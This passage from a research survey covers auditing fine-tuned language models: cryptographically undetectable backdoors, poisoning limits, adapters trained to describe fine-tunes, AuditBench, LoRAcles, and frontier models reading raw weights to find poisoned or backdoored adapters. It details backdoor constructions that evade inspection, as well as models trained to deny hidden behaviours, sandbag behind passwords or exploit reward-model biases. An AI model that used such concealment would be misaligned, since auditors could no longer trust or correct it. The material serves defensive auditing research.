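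The measurements also provide little information about individual training examples. Adapters needed updates of about the same size whether they were trained on the model's own training photographs or on new photographs of the same class. Arazzi and Nocera conclude that the method detects whether a model is familiar with a kind of content, not whether it memorised a particular image. They tested only image classifiers, and a language model that writes free text has no short list of classes to try.

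### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these detectors look for traces that an attacker left by accident. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could avoid leaving a usable trace. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets them get any application approved by altering it slightly.

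They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially) can tell the backdoored model from the original by querying it. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm also has the weights, the architecture and the training data.

Their black-box result applies to every classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker, which changes the network's output when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor, so trigger inversion fails. But the construction doesn't hide the checker, so someone inspecting the weights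 might notice it.

The white-box result covers two specific kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines, trained by the random Fourier features method:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right)$$

The method draws the first-layer weights $g_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. An attacker can draw the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems, which much post-quantum cryptography assumes are hard.

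The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. The security of this backdoor depends on a different assumption, that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This follows from the conjectured difficulty of finding a clique (a fully connected group of nodes) planted in a random graph.

In both cases the attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains honestly on the client's data, so a proof that the contractor followed the training procedure would not help unless it also covered the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the cosine backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other.

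The white-box theorem doesn't cover networks in which gradient descent trains every layer, as it does in nearly all modern image classifiers and language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights could survive such training. They also suggest that poisoned data is unlikely to produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, given existing methods for spotting it.

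*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, if the developer then obfuscates the network by rewriting it so that its workings are unreadable. The construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool. A backdoored obfuscated model can then look like an honest obfuscated one, but developers don't normally obfuscate the weights they publish.

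*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result in the other direction for ordinary poisoning. If the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels, the model has to learn that rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises the same triggers, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was a cryptographically hard function.

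This proof doesn't apply to the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which are inserted through the random numbers. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a trojan. The defender must already have inputs that set off the trojan, which someone who has only downloaded the weights usually lacks.

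## Models trained to describe a fine-tune in words

Trojan detectors and adapter classifiers test only for properties chosen in advance. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs to ask open questions and get answers in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a task called WeightDiffQA, in which the input is a base model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, and the output is a written answer.

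Weight deltas are hard to interpret, but researchers can easily create ones whose meaning they already know. The shadow-model method therefore works here too, with sentences describing each fine-tune as the labels.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

The method of Goel and colleagues, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a single LoRA adapter A that an investigator can add to any fine-tune of M. With A attached, the fine-tuned model should describe its own fine-tuning when asked. For training models $M_1, \dots, M_n$, each with a question $q_i$ and the right answer $y_i$, the loss is

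$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log p_{M_i+A}\left(y_{i,t}\mid q_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

where $M_i + A$ is the training model with the adapter's changes added to its weights, and $y_{i,t}$ is the t-th token of the answer. Training adjusts only A. Since A has to work on thousands of different models, it can't simply store one answer.

The delta and the adapter both add to the weights of M, so they can be applied in either order. M with A attached is therefore a reader that receives the delta as a change to its weights. Goel and colleagues chose this design because M can already use a delta applied to it, whereas a separate network would need a special encoder for it.

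They made the labelled deltas for their main test as follows:

1. Choose a topic, such as a basketball league or a television series. The topic is the right answer to "What topic have you been trained on?"
2. Have GPT-4o mini answer 270 everyday questions as a fan who keeps bringing up the topic.
3. Pick a random three-digit code as a secret trigger. Fine-tune the base model with a rank-1 adapter to give the fan's answers when a message begins with the right code, and to stay close to the base model's own answers when the code is wrong or missing.
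4. Repeat this for 4,760 topics. Train A on 4,660 of the models, and keep the other 100 for testing.

For Qwen3-4B, each of these adapters took about 29 seconds to train on one GPU and cost less than two cents, so the whole training set cost about $75. A language model scored how closely A's answers matched the true topics, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The table gives the average scores. In the first four rows, another language model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies.

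| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 everyday questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Asking directly, with the trigger | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| 20 everyday questions, with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well without the trigger as the 20 questions did with the trigger. Goel and colleagues gave an AI agent access to both the base and the fine-tuned model, but it did worse than the 20 questions. On Qwen3-4B, even 100 queries didn't help it much. The adapter's average score on Qwen3-4B rose with the number of training models, from 2.32 with 36 models to 3.78 with 145 and 4.73 with 1,165.

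In a second test, each model was fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to give that headline, which never appeared in the stories. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. A baseline that asked the fine-tuned model to write a story and then summarised it scored 3.65, so the adapter's advantage was smaller here than for behaviour hidden behind a trigger.

### Unfamiliar fine-tunes and missing triggers

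The adapter still scored at least 4.5 on Qwen3-4B when the test models had ranks from 2 to 64, and when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. When all the weights were fine-tuned, it scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The topic could still be found in the Qwen models, since asking them 20 questions with the trigger gave a score of 4.53.

The adapters failed on kinds of fine-tune they weren't trained on. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the adapter trained on news scored 1.22 on the topic models. Asking the models directly, with no adapter, scored 1.00 on the news models and 1.21 on the topic models. Each adapter had learned to describe only one kind of fine-tune, so an auditor would need to know the kind before choosing an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training set.

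Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test models right on any of five base models, the same result as random guessing. They suggest that naming the topic only requires setting off a version of the planted behaviour, while naming the code requires working backwards through whatever the model uses to recognise it. They call this explanation partly speculation. Similarly, a program that prints "yes" only for one password can store a scrambled version of the password, so someone reading the program can see that it may print "yes" but not what to type.

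### AuditBench

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a larger version of the method and tested it on fine-tunes that other researchers had designed to be hard to audit. Most of these came from AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, four models for each behaviour. The behaviours include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and quietly favouring one country's interests.

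Two of the four models learned the behaviour from transcripts of conversations that show it, and the other two learned it from synthetic documents. All four were then trained not to confess to it, two with supervised fine-tuning and two with KTO, a preference method that learns from separate examples of good and bad answers. The good examples were transcripts without a confession, and the bad ones were the original confessions.

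To compare auditing tools, AuditBench uses an investigator agent, a language model that chats with the target and can also use the tool under test. The agent ends each investigation with ten ranked guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and the investigation succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Shenoy and colleagues averaged the results over 16 investigations of each target.

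### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter is trained with the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning, but Shenoy and colleagues used a bigger base model, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the adapter on eight kinds of model.

| Kind | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
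| Heuristics | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a careful medical expert |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractors |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit statements of the behaviour from some of the training data so the models would have to learn it from examples. They then trained the adapter to describe each behaviour in the first person in reply to many differently worded questions.

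After supervised training, the adapter sometimes invented behaviours, so they added a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO). They applied the adapter to the 10% of training models that they had held back and collected its descriptions. A language model scored these from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired each description $y^+$ that scored at least 7 with a description $y^-$ of the same model that scored at least 2 points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. DPO lowers the loss

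$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the model with the current adapter gives a description, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before this stage. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when accurate descriptions gain probability relative to inaccurate ones. This stage improved the adapter most on AuditBench and on the models with distractors.

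The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter trained on six of the eight kinds. It succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. The six-point lead over the next-best tool is modest for a benchmark with only 14 separate behaviours. That tool was black-box, so an auditor could have achieved most of the success without the weights.

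Shenoy and colleagues then tried three other groups of models:

- **Covert fine-tunes.** Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers about each one into five guesses. These included the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter never mentioned the cipher.
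- **A model with a hidden goal.** Its makers had trained it to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Over 100 questions it admitted to 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to please a reward model.
- **Sandbagging models.** The UK's AI Security Institute had made two of these for an auditing game in which ten detection methods failed. An adapter trained on seven kinds of model, including sandbaggers, reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers about them, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

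The sandbagging result is the weakest of the three. The answers mostly described a model that needs a password for a certain kind of question, which fits the sandbaggers in the training data but not the two models being described. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model for comparison, and they concede that the two models might share some other feature with those sandbaggers. The hidden-goal result has a simpler explanation, since every training label described a single behaviour and none gave the reason behind a set of behaviours.

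### Model size and variety

Shenoy and colleagues consider base model size the most important of their changes. They trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 on the same five kinds of model, then asked about new behaviours of those kinds. The share of answers that named the behaviour rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

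Training on more kinds of model helped most with behaviours of those same kinds. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers rose from 20.5% with one kind to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five and then stopped rising. A developer can therefore prepare for a specific kind of misbehaviour by training on examples of it, but preparing for kinds nobody has thought of is much harder.

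The adapter doesn't need to be large. A rank-1 adapter on one layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model already contains the information in a form close to words, and that the adapter mainly gets the model to express it. An adapter can also report some of the base model's behaviour. When they used two AuditBench models as the base for new training models, the adapters described the original hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with none before.

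### False reports and memorised training models

Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as high, especially on the unmodified base model, and say that the invented behaviours tend to come from the training set. In one set of five guesses about a covert fine-tune, the first was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which the adapter often claims about other models too. The second, that the model follows instructions without questioning them, counted as correct. A success rate that accepts any of five or ten guesses doesn't reflect such errors, and an auditor with an unknown model has no judge to identify the right guess.

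The choice of training models also affects how readily the adapter reports bad behaviour. Including the benign role-play models lowered the share of correct answers about AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards describing harmless behaviour. If so, some of its success on AuditBench comes from a bias towards reporting bad behaviour, since every model there hides something bad.

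Another difficulty is that a few hundred training models are easy to memorise. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trained an introspection adapter on 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. By step 300 it had trained on each one about 18 times, and its training loss was close to zero. Its AuditBench score peaked around then and fell slightly afterwards.

Their remedy is to make additional training models by averaging existing ones:

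$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging two fine-tunes of the same base model usually gives a model that behaves partly like each of them. For AuditBench, a language model combined the two descriptions into one, which served as the label. No further fine-tuning was necessary.

When averages made up 75% of the training examples, the share of AuditBench answers that named the behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points to about 20%, a relative increase of 31%. Randomly scaling each delta up or down prevented the late decline but didn't raise the peak. On ordinary language tasks, averaging also made the adapter more reliable when the test models had different ranks, learning rates or numbers of training passes.

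The gain shrank to 0.36 points in the hardest of AuditBench's four settings, where models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and were trained with KTO not to confess to it. The ordinary introspection adapter had also barely helped there compared with using no adapter. Averaging can only recombine behaviours that the training models already have, and Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the models in this setting are too different from the training set.

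### LoRAcles

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, trains a separate copy of the base model to take the weights of a fine-tune's adapter as input and answer questions about them. This copy, called a LoRAcle, works without running the fine-tuned model, whereas Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters both run it with an extra adapter attached.

The project's model card *LoRAcle* explains how the weights enter, using a version for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model has 48 layers, each with seven types of adapted matrix. Some read from the residual stream, the running list of 2,048 numbers that each layer takes in and adds to, and others write to it. The method has four steps:

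1. Compute the SVD of each matrix's update, as Han and colleagues do for their canonical form, and keep the 16 largest pieces.
2. From each piece, take the input direction if the matrix reads from the residual stream, or the output direction if it writes to it. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions, each a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. Put 5,376 placeholder tokens before the question. After an early layer, add one direction v to the internal values h at each placeholder, scaled to match their length:

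$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

4. Let the model write its answer.

The reader can use these directions because they belong to the same space as its own internal values, so it works only on adapters for the same base model. The scaling in step 3 discards the singular values, so the reader receives the order of the pieces by size but not the sizes themselves.

The researchers train many LoRA adapters on small sets of pretraining documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents, so nobody has to invent behaviours and write labels. For the Qwen3-Coder-30B version, each of the roughly 13,400 training adapters took only 16 gradient steps. According to *LoRAcles*, performance on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters, although the method may need changes to scale further.

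The model card includes a useful control. It gives the loss on the right answers for 181 new adapters when the reader receives different directions:

| Directions given to the reader | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

The reader gives each token of the answer about 2.4 times as much probability (geometric average) with the right adapter's directions as with another adapter's, so it uses what is in the weights. Many of the details are still unreliable. According to the card, the reader usually gets the subject and the facts right but may attach a fact to the wrong name.

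The weight reader that Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained to recover skill documents failed the same kind of control. They argue that running an adapter is easier than reading it because the update ΔW affects the output only through its products with the internal values, ΔW·h, so a network that reads the numbers has to learn what the base model would have done with them. Their updates for different skills were also very alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. LoRAcles may have done better partly because its reader shares the base model's internal space, but the two projects also used different adapters, and LoRAcles asked for a short answer instead of a complete document.

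Reading the weights has an advantage when the fine-tuned model has learned to deny its behaviour, since the reader never asks it anything. *LoRAcles* also reports the first non-trivial success at describing semantic triggers, which depend on what a prompt is about. The failure of Diff Interpretation Tuning on triggers is consistent with this result, because that test used arbitrary digits. *LoRAcles* warns that its readers are prone to hallucination and describe only the most prominent changes. This limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes, and a commercial model's fine-tuning usually changes many things at once.

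### Comparing the scores on AuditBench

*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench, but its abstract gives no figure. Another of the project's model cards, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, reports that a LoRAcle for Qwen3-14B named the hidden behaviour in at least one of six answers for 27 of the 56 models (48.2%).

This is not comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, because that figure came from an agent that could also chat with the target and had ten guesses. The share of single answers that are correct is a closer comparison. All the figures in the table are for Qwen3-14B. Those from Boëlle and colleagues are calculated from the gain they report.

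| Method | Correct single answers |
|---|---|
| Introspection adapter, five kinds of training model (Shenoy and colleagues) | 10.0% |
| Introspection adapter, 520 training models (Boëlle and colleagues) | about 15% |
| The same with averaged models (Boëlle and colleagues) | about 20% |
| LoRAcle, 25,000 training adapters (ceselder) | 13.1% |

The questions and the judging still differ, and ceselder warns that the judging greatly affects the scores. Comparing answers with loose paraphrases of the true behaviours, instead of the official descriptions, inflates the LoRAcle's scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The 48.2% also somewhat overstates the LoRAcle's performance, because it comes from the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench itself. Another test on the same card, with the same number of directions, gave 35.7%.

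Every method in the table gave wrong answers at least four times out of five on this base model. An auditor can use such answers as leads, for example by testing whether a model really flatters its users.

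## General-purpose language models reading raw weights

Researchers trained introspection adapters and LoRAcles on hundreds or thousands of example fine-tunes. In a November 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, needs no such training. They reported that Astra can tell what a small neural network learned to do by reading its printed weights. They also had Astra write and repair networks, but only the reading experiments are relevant to inferring training data.

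Those experiments gave Astra different amounts of help. The table uses the results as listed by Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*.

| Question | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does this network play? | Printed weights only | 4 of 4 networks |
| Which shape does this image generator draw? | Printed weights only | 3 of 3 networks |
| Which language did this model learn, and which parts copy earlier text? | Weights and Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, copying parts exact in 3 of 3 models |
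| Which of two models is sycophantic? | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same | Attention patterns from running the models as well | 3 of 3 pairs |

A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user suggests. Finding one is the task most like a real audit, and Astra failed at it until it could run the models on its own prompts.

### A map in the first layer

A team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the first two experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both models fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the correct answers depended on the weights.

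Most of the information seems to come from the first layer. The input to these networks represents the game as a stack of 10 by 10 grids, one for each kind of object, such as the player's piece or the obstacles. A cell is 1 if it contains the object and 0 if not, and Astra's prompt identifies each grid. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights from a cell that is empty in every training example keep their small starting values. In Breakout, the paddle moves only along the bottom row, so only that row of the paddle's grid has large weights. In Pac-Man, the large weights trace the corridors of the maze.

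The first layer is therefore close to a map of where each kind of object appeared during training, and shuffling the weights destroys this map. The blogger Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn the unshuffled layer into a heatmap that a person can also read.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than this layout by training networks on three games of their own and asking Astra about each network three times. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and whacks it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra identified the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game every time. An earlier network with a hundredth of the training had used only six of the holes, and Astra identified those six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

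In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra correctly described a piece that moves down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but in all three runs it called the game Frogger and missed that the ship fires the hazards. In the third game, the player can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out in one run, reasoning that the two actions had to do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights but the player never moved up or down. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

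Astra recovered the layouts but mostly missed the rules, and Goworek and colleagues point out that an audit would need to catch this kind of behaviour.

### Remembered memory maps

When a network's inputs have no spatial layout, its first-layer weights can't be viewed as an image. Kundu trained four networks to play Atari games from the console's memory, 128 bytes that record things like the position of the ball. All four had the same number of inputs and outputs, so their shape didn't reveal which game each one played. With no tools and no list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in all five attempts each for Pong and Freeway, four of five for Breakout, and none of five for Ms. Pac-Man.

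Claude first looked for the bytes with the largest weights, and Kundu's calculations confirmed that it had found them. It often interpreted those bytes by recalling lists that researchers have published of what each byte means in popular Atari games, and 18 of 30 responses referred to a known memory layout. In Breakout, for example, bytes 99 and 101 hold the ball's position. Claude also found bytes with unusually large weights for Ms. Pac-Man, but it recalled no layout that fitted them. It relied less on recall for Freeway, because every action that moves the player up had a large positive bias.

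In another test, the networks' shape misled Claude. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs to make them all the same shape. That shape was the normal one for LunarLander, one of the four tasks, and Claude answered LunarLander in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then repeated the test with a different shape, which matched another benchmark. Claude was right in all 7 responses that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that didn't. In one correct response, Claude reasoned that an unused input gets no gradient and so keeps its starting weights (the same fact explains the heatmaps). It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and identified the task as Acrobot.

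### Language models: copying heads and sycophancy

Kundu repeated the experiment on character-level language models, which predict text one character at a time. One model was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Kundu removed the layers that convert characters to vectors and back, leaving about 7.1 million parameters and nothing to link them to particular characters. Claude could use Python to analyse the weights but could not run the models.

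Claude had to find the induction heads, the parts of the attention layers that look for an earlier occurrence of the current character and copy what came after it. Kundu ran the complete models on repeated random text and found one clear induction head in each. Claude listed that head in all 15 runs, although it usually listed others as well for the Python and English models. Claude multiplied weight matrices to work out what each head looks for and what it passes on, a method that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. Astra had used the same method without being prompted to.

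When Kundu asked which language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times. It had found a useful clue, that the Python model seemed to use 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others only 26 to 38, but it argued that the larger number also fitted English. Astra had identified all three languages in the original experiment, but on different networks, so the two results don't show which model reads weights better.

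Claude did better than Astra at spotting sycophancy, with 6 of 6 correct from the weights alone. Kundu had given it the vocabulary and the matrix that converts tokens to vectors. A model that repeats the user's answer has to copy answer labels such as "B" or "3" from the prompt to the output, and Claude could use this information to calculate how strongly each attention head does that. It isn't clear whether Astra had the same information.

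The task was also unusually easy because much of the sycophantic models' training consisted of copying a label. The six attempts covered only three pairs of models, and both attempts on each pair named the same head. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

### Image networks

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 as the training data of one classifier, with 90% confidence. It had found two groups of outputs in the last layer's weights, and these matched its expectations of CIFAR-10, where outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals in the standard order.

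Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the groups at their new positions but still named the classes in the standard order, so it labeled automobile and truck as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. Even when Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

Claude made similar mistakes with less familiar data. It named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and it mistook networks trained on handwritten Japanese characters for digit classifiers. A classifier of satellite images was 99.57% accurate, but Claude said with 70% confidence that it had been trained on animal photographs. Claude found a feature in this network that responded mostly to trees and favoured the output for trees, but it labelled that output "frog".

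Many of Claude's calculations were right, however. It inferred that one network had trained for about three steps, and Ahmed had stopped that network after three. Batch normalisation keeps a running estimate of each value's variance. The estimate starts at 1, and in PyTorch, a common programming library, each training step keeps 90% of the old estimate. If the new data adds little, the estimate after three steps is about 0.9³ = 0.729, which is close to the values in the network.

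Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with expectations about well-known datasets, and finds no evidence that it follows the computation from input to output. But Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and never asked Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input. Following the computation through 125,000 weights may also be too much for any reader without a calculator.

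### New ability or familiar analysis

Takehi and colleagues call this reading weights "natively", but others see the ability as more ordinary. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described Astra as surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included similar experiments that people had already done.

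Guessing alone can't explain the results, because Astra recovered the layouts of games from networks it could not have seen before. The ability is recent. According to Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 games and shapes right.

Every success that researchers have explained used a step that a person could program, such as finding the largest weights or multiplying two matrices. The approach is new in practice because nobody had to train a reader or tell the model which analysis to try. The model's answers were weakest when it had to identify the training data, which is the question that matters most here. Claude tended to name the best-known dataset that fitted a few clues.

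Without a control, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the weights. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reported success on one of the original examples with a much smaller open model. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model, it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

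Access to numerical tools may help language models read weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on ten tasks in which they could analyse a network's weights with code but not run the network. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1, though with only one run per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. One task was to name the concept that a fine-tune had taught, given the weight delta, but the averages don't show how well the models did on it.

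Size is a serious obstacle to reading weights as text. The game networks had fewer than 20,000 weights, and each weight took about 2.6 tokens in Kundu's most compact format. At that rate, a rank-8 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take about 170,000 tokens, and a fine-tune usually adapts many matrices.

### Poisoned models and malicious adapters

Takehi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that models like Astra could audit other models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving Astra two language models or two adapters as text files and telling it that one was poisoned or malicious, so guessing would be right half the time. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The table also shows results for Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller open model, excluding runs that hit the turn limit.

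| Astra had to find | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| A model poisoned by further training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| An adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | No better than chance |

The models in the first two rows had 190 million parameters. The poison made the model write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra noticed that a few special tokens, which rarely occur in normal text, had trained input vectors. In the clean model, the same vectors still looked like random starting values. The game networks showed the same effect.

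Astra wrongly took these tokens for the trigger. The gibberish consisted of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including the special tokens, and this probably left the trace. A poison that used only ordinary words might not leave one. The ten runs gave the same evidence about one poisoned model, so they show that Astra is consistent, but they don't show that it can detect poisoning in general.

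The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little extra training, so the two differed only by small changes spread across all the weights. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that the model had learned to stop early, which was also wrong.

For the persona test, the researchers made four adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two were harmless: one explained things as if to a child, and the other was gloomy and reluctant to help. Of the two malicious adapters, one always lied and the other ran a scam. Guessing would give 23 or more correct answers out of 32 only about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent, but the four adapters make only four different pairs of one harmless and one malicious adapter, so the attempts repeated pairs. Astra mainly relied on where the largest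 changes were, which for the harmless adapters was in the later attention layers. That pattern is not specific to lying or fraud, so it might not hold for other personas.

The backdoored adapters inserted malicious links or refused to help, but only when a keyword appeared. Astra scored 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 at two settings for how long it reasoned, and neither score differs significantly from chance. It never named the keyword or the hidden behaviour in the 64 attempts, and it didn't describe the malicious behaviour correctly in the other three tests either. Detectors trained on labelled adapters have been much better at telling backdoored adapters from clean ones.

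The tests were part of a three-day project. Goworek and colleagues say that Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code, and nobody has independently reviewed it. They expect that access to programming tools would improve the results.

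## Whether weight deltas alone can support an audit

An auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its base can compute the weight delta by subtraction. The audit then has to determine whether and where fine-tuning changed the model, what topic or behaviour it added, what triggers that behaviour, and whether the model is free of anything harmful. The auditor can use the delta to identify changes almost perfectly, but it provides hardly any evidence that the model is free of anything harmful.

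### Whether the model changed, and where

A weight delta shows whether two sets of weights are identical and, if not, exactly which matrices changed, so an auditor can use it to check a developer's claim to have retrained only certain layers. The rank of each matrix's delta also shows whether the change could have come from a small LoRA adapter. These checks require the right base model, and they can mislead if someone has reordered the neurons.

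The location of weight changes is weaker evidence of where a behaviour comes from. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a secret phrase came before the question. The early layers contained a clear trace of the phrase, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored the base values of every weight the method had examined. Resetting the layers that look suspicious therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

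### Singular vectors as new behaviours

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies the SVD to the delta to find out what a fine-tune added. When a layer's activations match an input direction v, the fine-tuned model adds a multiple of the paired output direction u. The paper treats the u's with the largest singular values as the behaviours that the fine-tune introduced. The training sum gives a reason to expect this, because if many training steps share the same input x, their outer products add up to a single rank-1 piece, $(\sum_t e_t)\,x^\top$, which can grow large. A trigger that appears in hundreds of training examples comes close to this case.

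They use these directions to monitor a model while people are using it:

1. In each layer, take the 20 largest output directions from the attention block and the 20 largest from the feed-forward block.
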